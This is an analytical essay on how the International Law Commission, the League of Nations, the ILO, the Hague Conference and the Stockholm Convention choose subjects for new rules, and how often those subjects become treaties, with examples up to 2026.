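At its 2018 session the ILC decided to put sea-level rise on its long-term programme, together with universal criminal jurisdiction, the power of a state to try certain crimes wherever they took place. The report of the International Law Commission (2018) cites the three criteria and the allowance for pressing concerns, and concludes that work on both topics would be a useful contribution. Low-lying countries, at least, clearly needed work on sea-level rise, and the legal questions were concrete. The topic was weakest on state practice, because no state had yet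 lost all its territory to the sea, so the allowance for pressing concerns probably helped.

The ILC moved the topic to its active programme in 2019, about a year after adding it to the long-term programme. It gave the work to a study group instead of a special rapporteur, a method it had first used in 2002 for a topic that seemed to need research more than draft articles. The group produced reports on the law of the sea, statehood and the protection of people, but the work did not lead to a draft convention. By the 2026 session the topic was no longer under consideration.

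Other topics have stayed on the long-term programme much longer. The ILC added the protection of shipwrecks beyond national waters in 1996, and the topic was still there at the start of 2012. In 2006 it added extraterritorial jurisdiction, which includes the power to prosecute crimes committed abroad. Twenty years later it approved an updated syllabus for that topic but had not begun work on it. Brierly and de Visscher had reported on much the same subject for the League in 1926.

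How long a topic has been on the list seems to matter little. Of the five topics the ILC added in 2011, four were under active study or complete by 2018, ahead of several added in 2006. Members may be more interested in recent proposals, especially if the person who wrote the outline is still on the ILC and willing to act as rapporteur.

General principles of law took a more typical path. These are principles found in many national legal systems that international courts can apply when treaties and custom give no answer. The Secretariat listed them among six possible topics in the International Law Commission's *Long-term programme of work* (2016). Because working out the content of all such principles could be an enormous task, the Secretariat suggested that the ILC instead give practical guidance on how to identify them. The ILC appointed a special rapporteur in July 2018 and adopted its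 final text in 2026, ten years after the proposal. Another of the six topics, the recognition of states, had been first on the 1949 list.

### Too little of general interest?

By 1999 there were complaints that the new procedure yielded too few topics of general interest. That December the Assembly encouraged the ILC to choose new topics "corresponding to the wishes and preoccupations of States" and to present outlines that would help governments decide. The wording is polite, but the Assembly would probably not have made this request if governments had been content with the choices so far.

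The list gives this view some support. From 1992 to 1999 the ILC added only five topics to its long-term programme: reservations to treaties, the effect of state succession on nationality, diplomatic protection, shipwrecks, and the unilateral acts of states. People who had lost their nationality when the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia broke up had good reason to care about the nationality topic, but reservations to treaties probably interested few ministers and even fewer voters.

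There is a case for such topics, because reservations affect every large treaty, including those on torture and children's rights, and few other bodies have the time or expertise to sort out the rules. A committee of lawyers may be most useful on matters that only lawyers notice. The ILC's members also have limited technical knowledge, although they can consult outside experts, as they did on shared natural resources and disasters.

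George Wickersham had already objected in 1927 to the preference of the League's committee of experts for safe subjects. He told the committee that it would be a mistake to choose "a subject of secondary importance" when the world wanted the rule of law to replace the rule of force. The ILC no longer had to restrict itself to subjects that could become treaties, yet it still often chose narrow ones, so the fear of failure at a conference cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps lawyers tend to choose topics on which they know how to make progress.

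In 2000 the ILC added five more topics. Shared natural resources and the expulsion of foreigners had obvious practical importance. The others were the responsibility of international organisations, the effects of armed conflict on treaties, and the fragmentation of international law, meaning the risk that its specialised branches develop conflicting rules. Since then the ILC has continued to choose both practical problems, such as disasters and sea-level rise, and more general legal questions, such as treaties over time and the identification of customary law.

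### From draft conventions to conclusions and guidelines

For its first few decades the ILC mostly wrote draft articles that governments could turn into a convention. By the end of 2011 its drafts had led to conventions on the law of the sea, statelessness, diplomats, consuls, treaties, state succession and international rivers, among other subjects. The most recent was the 2004 convention on state immunity. Since then the ILC has increasingly written texts that states are not meant to ratify.

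Draft articles read like a treaty and can become one. Draft conclusions usually explain how to find or interpret the law, for example what evidence proves that a custom exists. Guidelines give states or organisations advice on what to do. The distinctions between these forms are not strict, and members argue about them. In May 2026 Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the ILC, told his colleagues that their work on non-binding international agreements should be guidelines rather than conclusions.

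The 2026 session gives a fair picture of the mixture. The table uses the summary in the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session* (2026).

| Topic | Form of text | Position after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity of state officials from foreign criminal courts | 17 draft articles | Complete, with a recommendation for a convention |
| General principles of law | 12 draft conclusions | Complete, with a recommendation that the Assembly take note of them |
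| Subsidiary means for determining rules of international law | 13 draft conclusions | First reading complete |
| Disputes to which international organisations are parties | 12 draft guidelines | First reading complete |
| Non-binding international agreements | Draft conclusions | Five provisionally adopted |
| Piracy and armed robbery at sea | Draft articles | Drafting under way |
| Compensation for wrongful acts | Under discussion | First report considered |
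| Due diligence | Under discussion | First report considered |
| Succession of states in respect of state responsibility | None | Abandoned |

The shift is partly because the ILC took up more topics about how international law works, which gave it fewer occasions to draft a convention. A convention can oblige states to extradite a torturer, but it makes little sense to ask parliaments to ratify advice on how judges should identify general principles of law.

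The Commission had another reason to prefer conclusions to draft treaties. The 1983 convention on state property, the 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations and the 2004 convention on state immunity have not entered into force. Conclusions need no ratification, so courts can cite them even if governments do nothing.

But governments have not consented to such a text, even if they have commented on two drafts. A court may follow it if the reasoning is good, but a government that dislikes it can reply that the Commission's 34 lawyers have no power to make law. This trade-off is probably fair for topics on legal method, but it would be a poor one where the aim is to make a reluctant state change its behaviour.

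The work on officials' immunity is an exception to the trend and may test whether the ILC can still produce conventions on hard subjects. It concerns when one country's courts may prosecute another country's officials. Draft article 7 denies one kind of immunity for certain grave international crimes, and members adopted it by 23 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. The ILC usually works by general agreement, so a vote is a sign of serious disagreement. Governments whose own officials might face trial are unlikely to agree more easily than the ILC's independent experts did. The ILC seems to have recognised this, since it recommended that states draw up a convention "at the appropriate time".

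The ILC does not always produce a text on a topic it selects. By 2018 it was working on succession in respect of state responsibility, which concerns who must answer for a wrong if the state that committed it breaks up. In July 2026, after a working group had reported, the ILC decided not to pursue the topic further. A shortage of money can also slow the work. The UN's financial crisis cut the 2025 session to five weeks, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-sixth Session (2025)*, compared with eleven in 2026.

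### What the General Assembly does with the drafts

When the ILC recommends a convention, the General Assembly can agree, refuse or postpone the decision. It agreed fairly quickly on diplomatic relations, for which the ILC finished its draft in 1958 and governments adopted a convention in 1961. The gap between final draft and convention was two years for special missions (temporary diplomatic delegations) and three for international rivers.

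The Assembly was less receptive to arbitral procedure. The ILC recommended a convention in 1953, but the Assembly sent the draft back in 1955. The ILC then turned it into model rules that two states could choose to use for a particular dispute, and in 1958 it recommended that the Assembly adopt its report. This preserved some of the work, although the ILC was no longer asking governments to accept any general obligation.

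The ILC also proposed conventions on most-favoured-nation clauses in 1978, on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities in 2001, and on diplomatic protection in 2006, but none of these existed by the end of 2011. The lack of a convention on hazardous activities is particularly striking because many governments might have been expected to want rules on lawful activities that endanger neighbouring countries.

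The ILC's proposal for a treaty on crimes against humanity also came close to stalling permanently in the UN General Assembly. These crimes are acts such as murder, torture or enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court lets the court try people for them, but unlike genocide, they were not covered by a general convention requiring states to prevent and punish them at home and to cooperate with one another. The ILC completed draft articles in 2019 and recommended a convention. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) describes five years of stagnation before the Assembly decided in December 2024, in resolution 79/122, to open formal negotiations. On 12 and 13 October 2026, the Sixth Committee discussed the conference planned for those negotiations.

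The articles were ready throughout the delay, so a lack of expert preparation had little to do with it. The Assembly's decision committed governments to negotiations but did not require every government to support the convention. States can still weaken the text or decline to ratify it.

The Assembly took even longer to act on the draft on protecting people in disasters. The draft includes a state's duty to seek outside help when a disaster exceeds its capacity, and the conditions it may put on that help. The ILC finished the articles in 2016 and recommended a convention, but some governments feared that such rules would become an excuse for interference. In December 2024 the Assembly decided to work towards a binding instrument on this subject too.

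### New topics in 2026

In July 2026 the ILC added one topic, obligations *erga omnes*, to its active programme. These are duties that a state owes to the international community as a whole, not just to particular states. The ILC appointed Masahiko Asada as special rapporteur for the topic. It also added to its long-term programme the right of states to regulate under international investment law.

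The League's Assembly dropped piracy in 1927, partly because it didn't seem urgent or important enough, but the International Law Commission later took it up. The special rapporteur proposed 18 draft articles in his first report. The law on piracy is no less mature than it was in 1927, and governments have changed their minds about whether the subject deserves attention.

None of the topics that the ILC considered or added in 2026 is specifically about AI. The protection of personal data that crosses borders, which is closer to digital technology than most topics, joined the long-term programme in 2006 but was not under study in 2026. Due diligence may be more relevant to AI because it concerns the care that a state must take to prevent harm, including harm that private companies on its territory cause abroad. The special rapporteur's first report on due diligence mainly covered method, terminology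 and earlier material, and the ILC has not yet decided what form the final text will take.

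## How labour, chemicals and private-law bodies choose subjects

Governments set up the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to make labour standards, and it is now a specialised agency of the UN. It had already adopted 16 conventions when the League appointed its Committee of Experts in 1924. Governments choose the ILO's subjects together with the employers and trade unions that the rules will affect, rather than asking a committee of general lawyers to search international law for suitable topics.

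### Two annual discussions at the ILO

The ILO's Governing Body sets the agenda of the International Labour Conference, which meets every June. The Governing Body has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. Governments, employers' and workers' organisations and other international organisations can suggest subjects. The ILO's secretariat then describes existing law and practice in member states, and what a new standard might add. The Governing Body normally cannot approve an item at the session where it is first discussed, which gives its members time to consult at home. A government may formally object to an item, but the Conference can keep it by a two-thirds vote.

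This procedure mainly tests whether enough people want a standard. It does not require the well-developed state practice that the ILC looks for. Most subjects then go through two discussions, a year apart:

1. The secretariat sends governments a report on law and practice with a questionnaire, and they consult employers and workers before replying.
2. At the first Conference, a committee of governments, employers and workers decides whether to aim for a convention, a non-binding recommendation or both, and agrees on the main points.
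3. The secretariat turns these conclusions into a draft, and governments comment on it over the following months.
4. At the next Conference, a committee goes through the draft, and the full Conference votes. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

Unlike the delegates at The Hague in 1930, ILO delegates have a year to try to resolve the disagreements that emerge at the first discussion.

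The ILO recently used this procedure for platform work, which is paid work that people get through an app or website, such as delivering meals or driving passengers. According to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026), a study of gaps in existing standards came out in March 2023, and the subject then went on the agenda for June 2025. That year's discussion settled the new standard's form, basic definitions and scope. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the Conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. This was a little over three years after the study came out.

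The most contested question was whether platform workers are employees. Many companies treat them as self-employed, which often leaves them without a minimum wage or sick pay. The convention requires states to ensure that workers are correctly classified, based mainly on the facts of how they work and are paid. It does not include the presumption of employment that some people hoped for, under which a platform would have to prove that a worker was not its employee. Some protections apply whatever a worker's status, and a person must be involved in reviewing automated decisions that severely affect workers. The head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed each country's freedom to determine employment status under its own law, according to The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*. The nationality convention of 1930 had similarly left its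 central question to each state.

The large majority is weaker evidence of government support than it seems. Each country has four votes, two for its government and one each for its employers and workers. If every delegate votes, employers and workers together hold half the votes, so when they agree they need only a third of the government votes to adopt a convention. The European Union supported the convention but complained in its closing statement to the committee, *ILC114* (2026), that employers and workers had presented governments with their agreement as a "fait accompli". It also regretted that the committee had been unable to finish the accompanying recommendation, although the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reported two days later that there was one. The article also reported that the American and New Zealand governments voted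 against the convention and that the British and Indian governments abstained.

Adoption does oblige every member state, including those that voted no, to put the convention before parliament, or whichever authority can act on it, normally within a year. Parliament can still refuse. The convention needs only two ratifications to enter into force, according to Benin Web TV's *Digital economy* (2026), so it could soon be in force but bind very few countries. The ILO's 1996 convention on home work, another form of work that labour law often fails to cover, had fewer than 20 ratifications almost thirty years later.

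### The Hague judgments project

The Hague Conference on Private International Law is an intergovernmental organisation that makes treaties on cross-border private disputes. Its member states choose its projects, usually by consensus and after studies by its secretariat. In May 1992 the United States proposed a worldwide convention on court judgments in civil and commercial cases. A company that wins damages in one country may be unable to collect them if the loser's money is in another, because courts there can refuse to enforce the judgment. American courts were fairly willing to enforce foreign judgments, but foreign courts often resisted enforcing American ones. A 1971 Hague convention already covered the subject, but it applied only between countries that had also signed a separate agreement with each other, and it had no practical effect.

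The project began with a much broader plan, which included rules on which courts could hear a case. A 1999 draft sorted the grounds on which a court might claim jurisdiction into three groups. If a court used a required ground, such as the defendant's habitual residence in its country, other countries had to enforce its judgment. It could not use a forbidden ground. National law governed all other grounds, and other countries could decide whether to enforce a judgment based on them.

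The main benefit for the United States was having its court judgments enforced abroad, and European governments wanted limits on American jurisdiction in return. American courts could sometimes hear a claim against a foreign company because it did regular business in the country, even if the claim was unrelated to that business. They could also hear a case because the defendant had received the court papers in person during a short visit. The draft prohibited both grounds for jurisdiction. Negotiators had settled much of the text by majority vote, and in 2000 the United States told the Hague Conference that it could not accept the result.

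When governments met in June 2001, they tried to work by consensus but could not agree on business activity as a ground for jurisdiction, consumer contracts, intellectual property, or cases arising from the internet, which had barely been used for business in 1992. The meeting ended with a text full of alternatives and square brackets. As with territorial waters in 1930, each side would make its main concession only in return for something the other would not give.

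The Hague Conference then asked a small group to find a part of the subject on which consensus was likely. The group settled on contracts in which businesses name one country's courts to hear any dispute. Suppose a Mexican buyer and a French supplier choose the courts of Singapore. Under the 2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, the Singapore court must normally hear the case, other courts must normally decline it, and other parties to the convention must enforce the judgment. Governments found this easier to accept because the businesses had chosen the court themselves.

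Work on the wider question of enforcement resumed in the following decade and led to the Judgments Convention of 2019. Governments kept the duty to enforce judgments but dropped the attempt to control which courts hear cases.

| Text | Rules on which court may hear a case | Judgments that other parties must enforce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 1999, revised in 2001 | Required and forbidden grounds, with the rest left to national law | Those based on a required ground | No convention |
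| 2005 convention | Only for contracts that name one country's courts | Those of the chosen court | In force since October 2015 |
| 2019 convention | None | Those with one of several listed links to the court's country | In force since September 2023 |

Narrowing the subject produced two treaties after the broad version had produced none. It also let governments postpone questions about the internet and intellectual property until they understood them better. But the treaties leave out much of what had made the subject worth taking up. The 2005 convention does not help people who never signed a contract with the defendant, such as someone injured by a faulty machine, and it excludes consumers and employees. The 2019 convention excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and most competition cases. It covers physical injury, but generally only if the act that directly caused the harm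 took place in the court's country. If a manufacturer's mistake in one country injures a worker in another, a judgment from the worker's own courts may not qualify.

The convention also leaves each country free to claim jurisdiction as widely as before, so European governments did not get the limits they had wanted in the 1990s. The United States signed the first convention in 2009 and the second in 2022, but had ratified neither by early 2025. The second convention came 27 years after the American proposal, and the United States had gained little from making it.

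### How chemists test a pollutant

Persistent organic pollutants are carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things, travel far and cause harm. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in 2001 to eliminate or restrict them. It began with 12, including the insecticide DDT, and set out a procedure for adding more. Any party can nominate a chemical. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, made up of 31 government-nominated experts, then reviews it in three stages:

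1. The committee checks the nomination against the screening criteria in Annex D of the convention.
2. It writes a risk profile, which asks whether the chemical's long-range movement is likely to do enough harm to justify global action.
3. It examines possible controls, including their costs and the alternatives to the chemical, and decides whether to recommend a listing.

The Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all member governments, makes the final decision and can overrule the committee. According to the convention's text on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, a party may resubmit a nomination that the committee has set aside. If the committee sets it aside again, the Conference can still let it proceed. At the risk-profile stage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop a nomination.

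The screening criteria include numerical thresholds, which none of the legal bodies used. The table uses figures from the committee's 2006 risk profile to apply the criteria in the Stockholm Convention's *Annex D Information Requirements and Screening Criteria* to PFOS, a chemical used in stain-resistant coatings and firefighting foams.

| Test | Numerical threshold | Other ways to pass | PFOS |
|---|---|---|---|
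| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical is persistent enough | Half-life in water of at least 41 years |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | Build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring of wildlife | 2,796 to 3,100 times in fish; estimated 22- to 160-fold rise from prey to predator |
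| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over two days, if models suggest that it spreads mainly by air | Measurements far from any source | Found in Arctic animals |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm, or data on toxicity | Deaths of rat pups at a daily dose of 1.6 mg per kg of body weight |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to disappear. Log Kow measures how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. It is a logarithm, so a value of 5 means the chemical's concentration is 100,000 times as high in octanol as in water.

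PFOS easily passed the test for persistence but failed the numerical test for bioaccumulation. Fish can get rid of some of it through their gills, while polar bears and other animals that breathe air cannot. PFOS also binds to proteins rather than collecting in fat, so log Kow is a poor guide to its bioaccumulation. The committee therefore relied on the high levels found in predators. Under a strict cut-off of 5,000, it would have had to reject one of the most persistent chemicals ever nominated. Sweden proposed PFOS in 2005, and the Conference listed it in 2009 for restriction rather than elimination.

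The numbers still help because governments can use them to decide what evidence to collect before nominating anything. They also make disagreements more specific. In 2025 the committee considered brominated dioxins and furans, which form when people burn certain plastics and electronic waste. Up to 4,200 variants are possible, and most have never been tested, so the drafters inferred the toxicity of some from that of similar chemicals. The Chinese, Indian and Maldivian members objected that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental negotiations. The committee put off its decision. It can vote by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, as it did on the pesticide endosulfan, and those three members could not have blocked a vote on their own. It presumably chose to wait for more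 evidence rather than divide its members.

By May 2025 the Conference had listed all 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals that the committee had recommended. (The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a total of 22, apparently leaving out the three listed that month.) No nomination appears to have been dropped for good. The brominated dioxins were still under review, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026) named two flame retardants as new nominations for September 2026.

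Delays are more common. The committee agreed to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2006 and recommended listing them ten years later. It delayed the pesticide chlorpyrifos for a year because members questioned how severe its effects were. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible, took less time. *Persistent organic pollutants POPs policy information*, from Defra, the British environment ministry, shows that they passed the first screening in January 2022 and were listed in May 2025.

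A listing can also be weaker than the experts intended. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) reports that the Conference listed chlorpyrifos for elimination, but with a long list of temporary exemptions. For all three chemicals that year, governments added exemptions beyond those the committee had recommended. One committee member observed that some countries had looked into their own uses of a chemical only after the committee had finished. An environmental network complained that governments had added many exemptions "just in case". Governments that might have fought a listing can accept it and ask for an exemption, which probably helps explain why no listing has failed.

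### Adding to a list and making a new treaty

Changing the main text of the Stockholm Convention is almost as hard as making a new treaty. An amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the parties, currently 140 of 186, and binds only those that ratify it. A new chemical listing can take effect for most parties without ratification. The Conference can adopt it by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. It takes effect a year after the depositary notifies the parties, and a party that cannot accept it can opt out during that year. Some parties declared when they joined that no listing would bind them until they had ratified it.

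Most parties therefore have to comply with a listing unless they object to it, whereas a government that does nothing about a new treaty is usually not bound by it. This difference matters a great deal if many treaties fail through neglect rather than opposition.

Even when a treaty's list can be amended, new items may not get in. Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters may ship a listed chemical only if the importing country has not refused it, which is a lighter obligation than a ban. An expert committee again recommends chemicals, but the parties must agree to each listing by consensus. In 2022 they listed only two of the seven the committee had recommended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022). One meeting is not enough to establish a typical rate, but it suggests that the voting rule matters as much as having a list that can be amended.

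Whaling rules became easier to change once a commission could amend the details. The 1931 convention had no procedure for adding catch limits, so governments had to negotiate again. In 1946 they put the limits and seasons in a schedule that a commission could amend by a three-quarters vote. An amendment bound every government that did not object in time, so a country that hunted many whales could still exempt itself.

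Governments can add to a treaty's list only the kind of thing the treaty covers. Mercury travels far and builds up in fish, as persistent organic pollutants do, but it is an element and not an organic compound, so governments negotiated a separate convention on it, adopted in 2013. Governments also have to negotiate the treaty that creates the list, and they would have to do the same for a list of restricted AI systems.

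Comparing the Stockholm record with the League's, in which eleven subjects on the first list led to one convention in 1930, would be misleading. The League's experts listed subjects before studying them, while a government nominates a chemical after reading the criteria and gathering data, so weak candidates rarely reach the committee. Delegates at The Hague had to agree on every obligation from the beginning, whereas the parties to the Stockholm Convention have already accepted the obligations and need only decide whether to apply them to one more chemical, and with what exemptions. Countries that dislike the arrangement can stay out, as the United States has, and so have no vote on new listings. On the League's list, persistent organic pollutants would have been a single subject, and governments reached a treaty on it a little over four years after launching negotiations.

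## How many candidates survive, and what explains the losses

The League's experts began with eleven subjects in 1925, and the conference of 1930 produced a convention on one of them. The success rate depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Subjects | Share with a convention after the 1930 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-committees set up in April 1925 | 11 | 9% |
| First questionnaires, January 1926 | 7 | 14% |
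| Proposed for a general conference, 1927 | 5 | 20% |
| Sent to The Hague | 3 | 33% |

The figure of one in three covers only what the conference did with the subjects it received. One in seven also includes the cuts governments made in 1927, and one in eleven adds the cuts the experts made on their own. A government thinking of proposing a subject should use the lowest figure, because it doesn't yet know whether the experts will keep its subject. Even that figure is too high, since the experts had already postponed all questions of war and neutrality.

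With so few subjects, a single treaty changes the result a lot. The whaling convention of 1931 grew out of the questionnaire on the products of the sea, and counting it raises the rate for the first questionnaires from one in seven to two in seven.

The ILC's 1949 list has had much longer to produce results. Seven of its fourteen topics have led to a convention that is now in force. The share rises from half to 57% if one includes the convention on state immunity, which is not in force, and to 71% if one also includes the non-binding texts on state responsibility and arbitration. The seven topics with conventions in force are 28% of the 25 that the ILC reviewed when choosing its list.

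The count depends just as much on the date at which one stops. Five years after the ILC chose its list, governments had not adopted a convention on any of the topics. By the end of 1959 they had adopted conventions on two of the fourteen, the same proportion as for the League's first questionnaires. The number reached six by the end of 1969, seven in 1978 and eight in 2004. A good deal of the ILC's better record therefore comes from allowing more time.

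### Subjects that came back

Most of the subjects the League failed to settle eventually got a treaty. The table counts from the year the League sent governments a questionnaire.

| Subject | Questionnaire | Later convention | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial waters | 1926 | 1958, without a breadth; 1982, with one | 32 and 56 |
| Piracy | 1926 | 1958, as part of the convention on the high seas | 32 |
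| Diplomatic privileges | 1926 | 1961 | 35 |
| Consuls | 1927 | 1963 | 36 |
| Treaty-making | 1926 | 1969 | 43 |
| Lawsuits against foreign states | 1927 | 2004, not in force | 77 |

Governments have now made conventions on all or part of six of the first seven subjects, if nationality and whaling are counted. The exception is the responsibility of states for damage to foreigners. Many governments have instead protected foreign investors through treaties between pairs of countries.

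Of the subjects the experts dropped in 1926, extradition and crimes committed abroad still have no general worldwide convention, and limitation seems to have none either. But part of de Visscher's idea about extradition survives in treaties on particular crimes, including torture. These treaties oblige a state to submit a suspect's case to its own prosecutors if it does not extradite him.

These intervals probably exaggerate how difficult the subjects were. The League held no codification conference after 1930, and the Second World War interrupted most other work of this kind. Many more states were independent by the 1960s, and some may have preferred written rules they had helped negotiate.

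Politis may have been right that agreement on diplomatic privileges was difficult in 1927, even though governments reached it later. A body that drops a subject could reasonably set a date to reconsider it.

### Fewer new treaties since 2000

States have been making fewer new treaties. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, counted the new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, excluding amendments, protocols and annexes to older ones. They found 34 to 37 in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013.

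The zero for 2013 can't be right for the whole year, because governments adopted treaties on the arms trade and on mercury that year, and the Secretary-General is the depositary of both. But the decline also appears in the larger UN Treaty Series, where Pauwelyn and colleagues found 406 multilateral entries for the 1990s and 262 for the 2000s.

Their count of completed treaties would fall if governments proposed fewer subjects, even if the same share succeeded, so it cannot show that a subject's chances have become worse.

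The decline may be partly because states already have treaties on many of the obvious subjects. Governments have also turned to less formal cooperation. The World Health Organization (WHO) produced its first convention, on tobacco, in 2003, but used non-binding strategies for diet in 2004 and alcohol in 2010. The International Organization for Standardization had fewer than 10,000 standards in 2000 and more than 19,000 by the time Pauwelyn and colleagues wrote.

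*Treaty Stasis* (2017), an essay by a lawyer who works on international cooperation, offers a more optimistic explanation. It argues that a shift from multilateral treaties to bilateral and non-binding agreements can be a normal sign that the legal framework works. Once states have a general convention on a subject, they may need only smaller arrangements under it.

Much lawmaking has also moved into the regular meetings of treaty members, called conferences of the parties. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* describes them as essentially international legislatures. When members of the Stockholm Convention add a chemical to its list, most of them take on a new legal duty, but the number of treaties stays the same. The decline in new treaties therefore overstates the decline in new binding rules, though it is hard to tell by how much.

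### Problems that never get a treaty

A list of treaties leaves out the problems on which governments have never made one. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) proposed studying these problems by looking for areas in which at least three countries had a national policy but no multilateral agreement existed. They also required that states could all gain from cooperating, and that at least one other condition, such as public pressure, favoured agreement. These two requirements were meant to exclude cases in which nobody would expect a treaty, such as street litter.

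They distinguished between problems on which governments had made no serious attempt at a treaty, those on which negotiations were stuck, and those on which governments had given up. They then described six cases chosen as illustrations. The cases show how treaties fail to appear but can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Competition policy, which covers cartels, monopolies and mergers, has been on the international agenda for about as long as the League's subjects. The League issued a report on restrictive business practices in 1927, and the US Congress later rejected a trade charter that included rules on them. The United States and the European Union both returned to the subject in the 1990s. American authorities enforce competition law mainly through courts and European ones mainly through administrative agencies, and neither side wanted to adopt the other's system. The result was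 a network of competition authorities that publishes non-binding advice. A similar disagreement about regulation prevented a treaty on the privacy of personal data.

Industrialised countries tried to launch negotiations on a forest convention in the early 1990s. Developing countries objected that it would let others interfere in their affairs. Brazil and the United States later led the opposition, while Canada, France, Norway and Russia wanted a convention. In 2000 delegates gave up on a binding agreement for the time being and created a UN forum for further talks. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, both camps then helped make the forum weak. Opponents did not want it to interfere with national policy, and supporters hoped its failure would prove the need for a treaty.

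Coral reefs are the most puzzling case. Scientists and environmental groups wanted action, no organised interest opposed it, and the United States, Japan, France and Australia supported international work on reefs. Yet governments had never begun to negotiate a treaty. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that this was because scientists could not show that the loss of reefs in one country harmed others. Each government could protect its own reefs without a treaty. They make the same argument about forests, where scientists had reliable data on how fast trees were disappearing but not on the effects across borders.

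The two remaining cases were tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range, and small arms, such as rifles. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to reduce their tactical nuclear weapons, but without a treaty or any means of verification. Russia confirmed the Soviet promise after the Soviet Union broke up. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted firmer rules but had little to offer or threaten. On small arms, exporting countries protected their industries, and a UN conference in 2001 agreed only on a non-binding programme against illegal trade.

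The arms trade treaty of 2013 has since set rules for legal transfers of small arms as well. A problem without a treaty in 2007 could still get one later, as piracy did after 1927.

### Plastics, pandemics and the high seas

Three recent negotiations have reached very different stages, although all three involved large conflicts of interest.

Governments began work on a plastics treaty in 2022 and set a two-year deadline, which they missed, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Another round in Geneva in August 2025 also ended without a text. About 100 countries want the treaty to limit global plastic production, while the United States and Saudi Arabia are among those opposed, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Opponents would rather the treaty deal with waste. Negotiators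 are due to meet again in Nairobi in March 2027.

The WHO's members did adopt a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on how countries share dangerous viruses and bacteria and who gets the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the disagreement as mainly between richer and poorer countries. Richer countries want everyone to upload genetic data quickly to a database that scientists can easily use. There is a good precedent for this. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and companies used it to develop vaccines quickly.

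Poorer countries remember waiting for those vaccines while rich countries bought several times what they needed. Some want a closed database whose users would have to register and sign a contract with the WHO. The contract might require a company to supply part of its output at a reduced price. The exchange is difficult because a country gives up its data at the start of an outbreak and has to trust that it will receive vaccines months later, when every government wants them for its own people.

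The unfinished annex is delaying the whole agreement. A ninth round of talks ended in November 2026 without a final text, though negotiators said they had made significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They planned three more sessions, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

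The high seas biodiversity treaty has gone much further. It covers ocean life beyond any country's jurisdiction and provides for marine protected areas and environmental impact assessments. allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026) dates its adoption to June 2023, by consensus, after nearly two decades of negotiations. Suárez had asked for reserved zones at sea in his report for the League 97 years before the treaty was adopted.

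Ratification was fast by comparison. The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and had the necessary 60 ratifications by 19 September 2025, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. According to the Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), it entered into force in January 2026 and had 100 parties by September, when Germany, Canada and Australia joined within a week of one another. The nationality convention of 1930 took seven years to enter into force. The High Seas Treaty's first conference of the parties is due in New York in January 2027, so nobody can yet say how much ocean it will protect.

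### Testing the explanations

Most research on how treaties come about has looked only at successes, so, as Dimitrov and colleagues point out, it has no control group. Scientists were active on coral reefs, for example, but governments did not agree on a treaty. Someone who studies only existing environmental treaties would miss that case and might conclude that an active community of scientists makes governments agree. Explanations of failure likewise need to be checked against cases where governments did agree, to see whether the supposed cause was present there too.

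**Low importance** explains losses early on, when a committee or assembly decides what to leave off the agenda. It helps explain why the League dropped piracy. It does not explain why negotiations fail, since delegates got stuck on pandemics soon after one had killed millions of people. Importance may even make agreement harder, because governments have more to lose.

Outside codification, unsettled law is a weak explanation for why subjects fail to become treaties. In 1927 the League dropped diplomatic privileges as a subject, even though states had long-established customs on it. Governments have made treaties on outer space and persistent pollutants, where there was little existing law to write down.

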